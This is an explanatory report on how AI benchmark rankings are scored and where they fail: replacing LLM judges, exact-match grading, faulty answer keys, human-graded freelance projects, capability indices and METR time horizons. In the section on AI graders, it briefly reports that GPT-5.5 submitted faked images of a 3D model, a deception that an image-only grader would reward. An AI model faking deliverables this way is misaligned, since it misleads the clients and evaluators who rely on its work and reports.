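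When organisers replace a judge, they can have the old and new judges mark the same stored answers and publish both series of scores. A small set of shared answers is enough to detect many changes. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, upgrading to a newer version of the same model shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. Re-marking 20 essays revealed four of the five shifts.

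If the new judge is equally strict or lenient towards everyone, adding a constant links the two scales. This fails when the new judge changes the order, as in this invented example:

| Contestant | Old judge | New judge | New judge plus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 74 | 78 |
| B | 76 | 78 | 82 |
| C | 60 | 52 | 56 |
| D (new) | – | 77 | 81 |

The new judge scores A, B and C 4 points lower on average, so the organiser adds 4 to D's score and enters it in the old table. D now ranks first with 81 points, ahead of A with 80 and B with 76, but the only judge that has read D's answers prefers B. Stretching the scale would not help either, because any rule that preserves the order of the old scores keeps A above B.

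Zhang and Yang measured how often this happens by having old and new versions of three models mark the same research proposals. The changes in average mark are in standard deviations (SD).

| Upgrade | Change in average mark | Share of the top 30% replaced | Excess over repeated runs of one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter | 39% | 35 points |
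| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Gemma's average hardly moved, and the small change could be due to chance. But the new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest third. Adjusting scores by a constant based on the average would not have corrected either change.

The Mistral upgrade created its own ceiling effect, because the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same mark. The judge could still detect differences between proposals. It wrote specific comments on each one, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. Rewording the instructions partly restored the spread of marks.

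Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge on a common set of about 48 items. They would reject the judge if more than half of its marks are identical, and mark everything again if the order changes more than it does between two runs of the same judge. They would adjust the scale only if the order holds. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the two judges put 33% of proposals on opposite sides of a pass mark, and adjusting the scale reduced this to 19%. The adjustment could not change the order of the proposals. The proposals came from conference submissions, so this study did not test judges on stronger contestants either.

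Organisers who keep the models' answers can often afford to judge them all again. Rejudging the 69 models on Arena-Hard's November 2024 table would cost roughly $1,400, at about $20 per model. If the old judge has not marked all the common answers, the organisers need to run it before its provider withdraws it. One judge became unavailable partway through the essay study.

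## What checkable tasks and expert grading offer instead

Organisers can also replace the AI judge with tasks that a program can mark, or with experts paid to grade the work. Neither guarantees that the best models will be easier to tell apart. A test marked by a program can still have too few questions or a faulty answer key, and expert grading is slow.

### What developers cite for new models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 with a table of fourteen benchmarks (Vonk, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*). One of them is the Remote Labor Index, in which people grade finished freelance projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) also lists results that outsiders could check without a leaderboard, such as three working electronic devices and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours.

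The table for the previous version, Fable 5.1, opened with Terminal-Bench-Science, in which a model plans a scientific investigation, carries it out on a computer and checks its own work. According to the software company Vellum, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, Claude Opus 5 29.0%, Claude Fable 5 24.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 22.4%, with standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points. Fable 5.1 clearly leads, but the other three are too close to rank, because a gap between two of them is statistically significant only at about 10 points or more.

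Outside evaluators face the same problem. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page ranks agents on banking, law and consulting tasks that take professionals several hours. The top five scores range from 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 65.8% for Claude Opus 5, and the intervals around even those two scores overlap.

Some comparisons of leading models still use AI judges. GDPval-AA uses them to compare professional work, and other tests use one to decide whether a final answer matches a key. That matching is a much narrower task than judging in Arena-Hard.

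### Marking by exact match

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian medical rules. In one question, a clinic wants to quote patients' Google reviews on its website, and the model has to say whether the law allows this and what the maximum fine is for an individual. The model fills in a short form, and a program compares each field with the answer key (not allowed, 60,000 Australian dollars). Every field must match for the answer to count. Twelve of the 28 models got this question right.

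The 28 models form 378 pairs. The confidence intervals separate 155 of these pairs, and a paired test separates 154. But neither method separates any of the five best models that Epstein reached through the same commercial service:

| Model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92.7% | 87.1–96.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.0% | 86.2–95.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.9% | 76.9–89.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.2% | 76.1–88.5 |
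| Claude Fable 5 | 82.2% | 74.9–87.8 |

With no AI judge involved, the main limit here is the number of questions, since at most 137 counted towards each score. If the scores stayed the same, it would take about 200 questions to separate GPT-6 Astra Pro from Fable 5.1 by the overlap rule, and about 7,500 to separate Fable 5.1 from Fable 5.

The two GPT-6 models are probably better than the other three, although the tests didn't confirm it. Epstein's paired test corrected for making 378 comparisons. After 154 pairs had been confirmed, the next pair needed a difference that chance would produce less than once in about 4,500 tests. Chance would produce a gap as large as the one between GPT-6 Astra Pro and Fable 5 about once in 120 tests, which would have been significant in a single test planned in advance.

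Exact matching also rejected some correct answers. A model lost the point if it wrote "the entire limb" where the key had "entire_limb", or used a dash instead of a hyphen. Epstein added answer options to nine such questions and reran every model on them. All the scores rose, by 0.3 to 4.8 points, and the two GPT-6 models separated from Gemini 3.8 Flash for the first time. Choosing from a list is easier than recalling an answer, so better marking may not explain the whole rise.

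The form lets a model decline to answer, so confident mistakes can be counted separately. These mistakes made up 6.6% of GPT-6 Astra Pro's answers and 47.8% of Llama 4 Maverick's. Five other questions, scored separately, cover points on which the official guideline gives no recommendation. The models gave one anyway in 82% of their answers to these questions.

When Epstein supplied the text of the relevant rule, 86% of the models' failures on the main questions disappeared. The ranking therefore mostly reflects which models remember Australian rules, and it may not hold for a product that looks them up.

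### When the marking program is wrong

A faulty grading program can distort a ranking as badly as a poor AI judge. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review six physics benchmarks on which leading models seemed to do poorly. Of 308 apparent model errors, 194 came from a faulty question or answer key, 95 came from the grader, and only 19 were real mistakes by the model.

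PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, two of the six, use fixed rules to compare formulas. PHYBench's program once gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent form √6P/18. The next table shows the scores on PHYBench and on CritPt, a set of research-level problems, before and after the review.

| Model | PHYBench before | PHYBench after | CritPt before | CritPt after |
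|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5% | 90.2% | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.5% | 87.6% | 28.6% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 89.9% | 17.7% | 54.6% |

Correcting faulty marking changed the gap between Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol on both tests. Gemini had led by 20 points on PHYBench, but the two were level after the correction. On CritPt, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead grew from 14.6 points to 32.9.

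Ansari and colleagues graded the corrected tests with an AI judge that had the repaired answer keys, much as GPT-5 mini graded answers in the Omni-MATH audit.

The scores before and after do not cover exactly the same questions, because the physicists removed 13 faulty ones from PHYBench. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed all 13 in an earlier run, so removing them favours that model. On CritPt, Gemini's deficit is partly due to its lack of the tools that the other two models could use.

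The corrected PHYBench scores are only 2.6 points apart on 87 questions. The test was already nearly saturated when its published scores made the models appear to fail most of it.

### When models correct the answer key

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations collected from theoretical physicists, each of which would typically take a world expert a day or less. The questions specify numerical values, which turn formula answers into numbers that a program can check without an AI judge or formula matching. For example, a question about how fast hypothetical particles called axions turn into light asks for the rate at two particular masses.

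GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 27 and GLM 5.3 solved 21. At first, Astra seemed to have got several more wrong, but the physicists who had supplied those problems rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors. Astra's answers to those problems all matched the corrected solutions.

Without that second check, errors in the answer key would have limited the top score, as the faulty problems in Omni-MATH do. If three of the 50 reference answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 94%, and a model that repeated the experts' errors would gain points for them.

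The same thing happened on one AusClinBench question, about how long a patient needs preventive treatment after rheumatic fever. Epstein had taken the answer from a 2017 review, but the national guideline had changed in 2020. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current rule and lost the point, while eight gave the old rule and gained it.

If most models disagree with the answer key, that is a reason to check the key, but it doesn't prove the key is wrong. On one of Epstein's billing questions, eight of nine models gave the same answer, which was wrong according to the official source.

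Even with a corrected key, TheoPhysEval can't reliably rank the two best models. With web access, Astra solved every problem Opus solved and three more. If the two were equally good and differed on three problems, the same model would solve all three a quarter of the time. Without web access, both solved 46. Each model attempted the problems only once in each setting, so another run might give slightly different totals.

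*PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of 106 problems based on recent physics research, points out that a faulty derivation can also lead to a correct number. Someone therefore still has to read the reasoning in research of that kind.

### Paying people to grade finished work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests models on work that has no single right answer, such as a product design, an animated video or a small game. It contains 240 real projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. Each consists of the client's brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours, and together the projects were worth about $144,000.

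Three trained graders independently compare each AI submission with the professional's work and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass by majority vote. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking criteria for each project, but a submission could meet all of them and still look unprofessional.

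At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of projects and the weakest passed 0.8%, a difference of about four projects. The test had a floor effect because nearly all the models scored too low to tell them apart. To separate them, graders also judged which of two AI submissions was closer to acceptable. The resulting Elo ratings ranged from 411 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 509 for Manus, with the professionals fixed at 1,000.

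Graders agreed on 94.4% of pass-or-fail decisions, but this is weak evidence of careful judgement. If each grader passed a random 3% of submissions, two graders would still agree 94% of the time. When graders compared two AI submissions, they had three verdicts to choose from and agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They rarely preferred opposite submissions. Mazeika and colleagues expect pass-or-fail agreement to fall as the work becomes more complex.

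Scores rose quickly. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on results from the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the index. In Anthropic's November table, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. With 240 projects, a score of 41% could vary by about ±6 points by chance, so Fable 5.2's lead is clear.

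The scores in this series are only roughly comparable because the agents' working conditions also changed. In the July tests, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project and the other new models up to $50. The agents also had a new procedure in which a second AI agent inspected the work like a demanding client and sent it back for changes, so the systems being tested now included an AI judge.

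Grading takes the most time. An average pass-or-fail decision took 11.4 minutes, so three graders need about 137 hours in total to each grade one model's 240 projects. Comparing two models directly takes about 209 hours.

### How closely AI graders match the experts

The Center for AI Safety tested whether AI graders could replace people on the Remote Labor Index. It calibrated the graders on older models' work, then had them grade newer models. The graders overstated GPT-5.5's score by a factor of almost three and Claude Opus 4.8's by a factor of about two and a half, but they ranked the models in roughly the right order.

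Human graders passed 8.3% of Opus 4.8's projects and 6.3% of GPT-5.5's, so Opus was ahead by about a third. The AI graders would have passed roughly 21% and 19%, reducing that lead to about a tenth. The AI graders' errors were larger for the weaker model, a pattern that can reverse a close ranking.

AI graders have difficulty opening and inspecting professional files. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its 3D model. A grader could discover this only by opening the model and examining its shape, so one that looked only at the images would reward the deception.

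AI graders come closer to matching experts on simpler files. GDPval, the set of professional tasks behind GDPval-AA, has an automated grader as well as human experts. OpenAI reported in 2025 that this grader agreed with experts about 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other about 71%. But the Remote Labor Index results show that agreement measured on one generation of models may not hold for the next.

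### Combining tests on one scale

No single test suits both old and new models, so some evaluators combine many. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope a that describes how sharply scores rise with ability:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−a(C − D))

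A computer finds the values that best fit all the recorded scores. The formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with a test in place of the opponent. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' results connect those tests.

An invented example with a slope of 0.1 shows why the index still depends on hard tests:

| Test | Difficulty | Model with ability 174 | Model with ability 169 | Gap |
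|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old test | 130 | 98.8% | 98.0% | 0.8 points |
| New test | 172 | 55.0% | 42.6% | 12.4 points |

If every test were like the old one, a few wrong answer keys could hide the difference. Combining saturated tests does not remove their ceiling.

Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it about a week later. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, so a test of real work could still measure improvement beyond the two leaders.

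Models that tie on one scale can also have different strengths. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared the newest models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. A programmer and a lawyer might therefore choose different models even if the overall scores were equal.

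The ranking of models can change with the choice of tests. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that one version of a widely cited independent index put Fable 5.1 ahead by 66 to 61, while the next version gave both models 53. The size of a gap is even harder to interpret. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can usually show which model is better but not by how much, because a small difference in score may correspond to a large difference in ability, or the reverse.

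### When tasks become too long for people to time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long skilled people take to do each task, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

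This scale has no fixed top, but extending it requires ever longer tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that METR had to build new tasks because most of its original ones took people eight hours or less. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost over a million dollars.

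If the horizon kept doubling at the same rate for another year, it would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks of that length would take about 27,000 hours of work. New models might well become too strong for the test before the people had finished.

Human results also stop being a useful reference when models outperform people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. A program can still measure how fast optimised code runs, but the human result no longer marks the top of the scale.

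### What the checkable tests leave out

Automatically graded tests mainly cover the skills that models are improving at fastest. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can train models directly on such tasks because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that other skills may not have improved as quickly, so a ranking based only on checkable tasks may be a poor guide to those skills.

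Human grading covers more kinds of work, but the Remote Labor Index still leaves out tutoring, team projects and anything whose results take months to appear. Chandra and colleagues note a similar gap in physics, where a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in a project, after someone has decided which question is worth asking. In their experience, current agents are poor at choosing the question.

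METR has begun to test such judgement directly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring the quality of philosophical arguments. This task is similar to an AI judge's scoring of open-ended answers.
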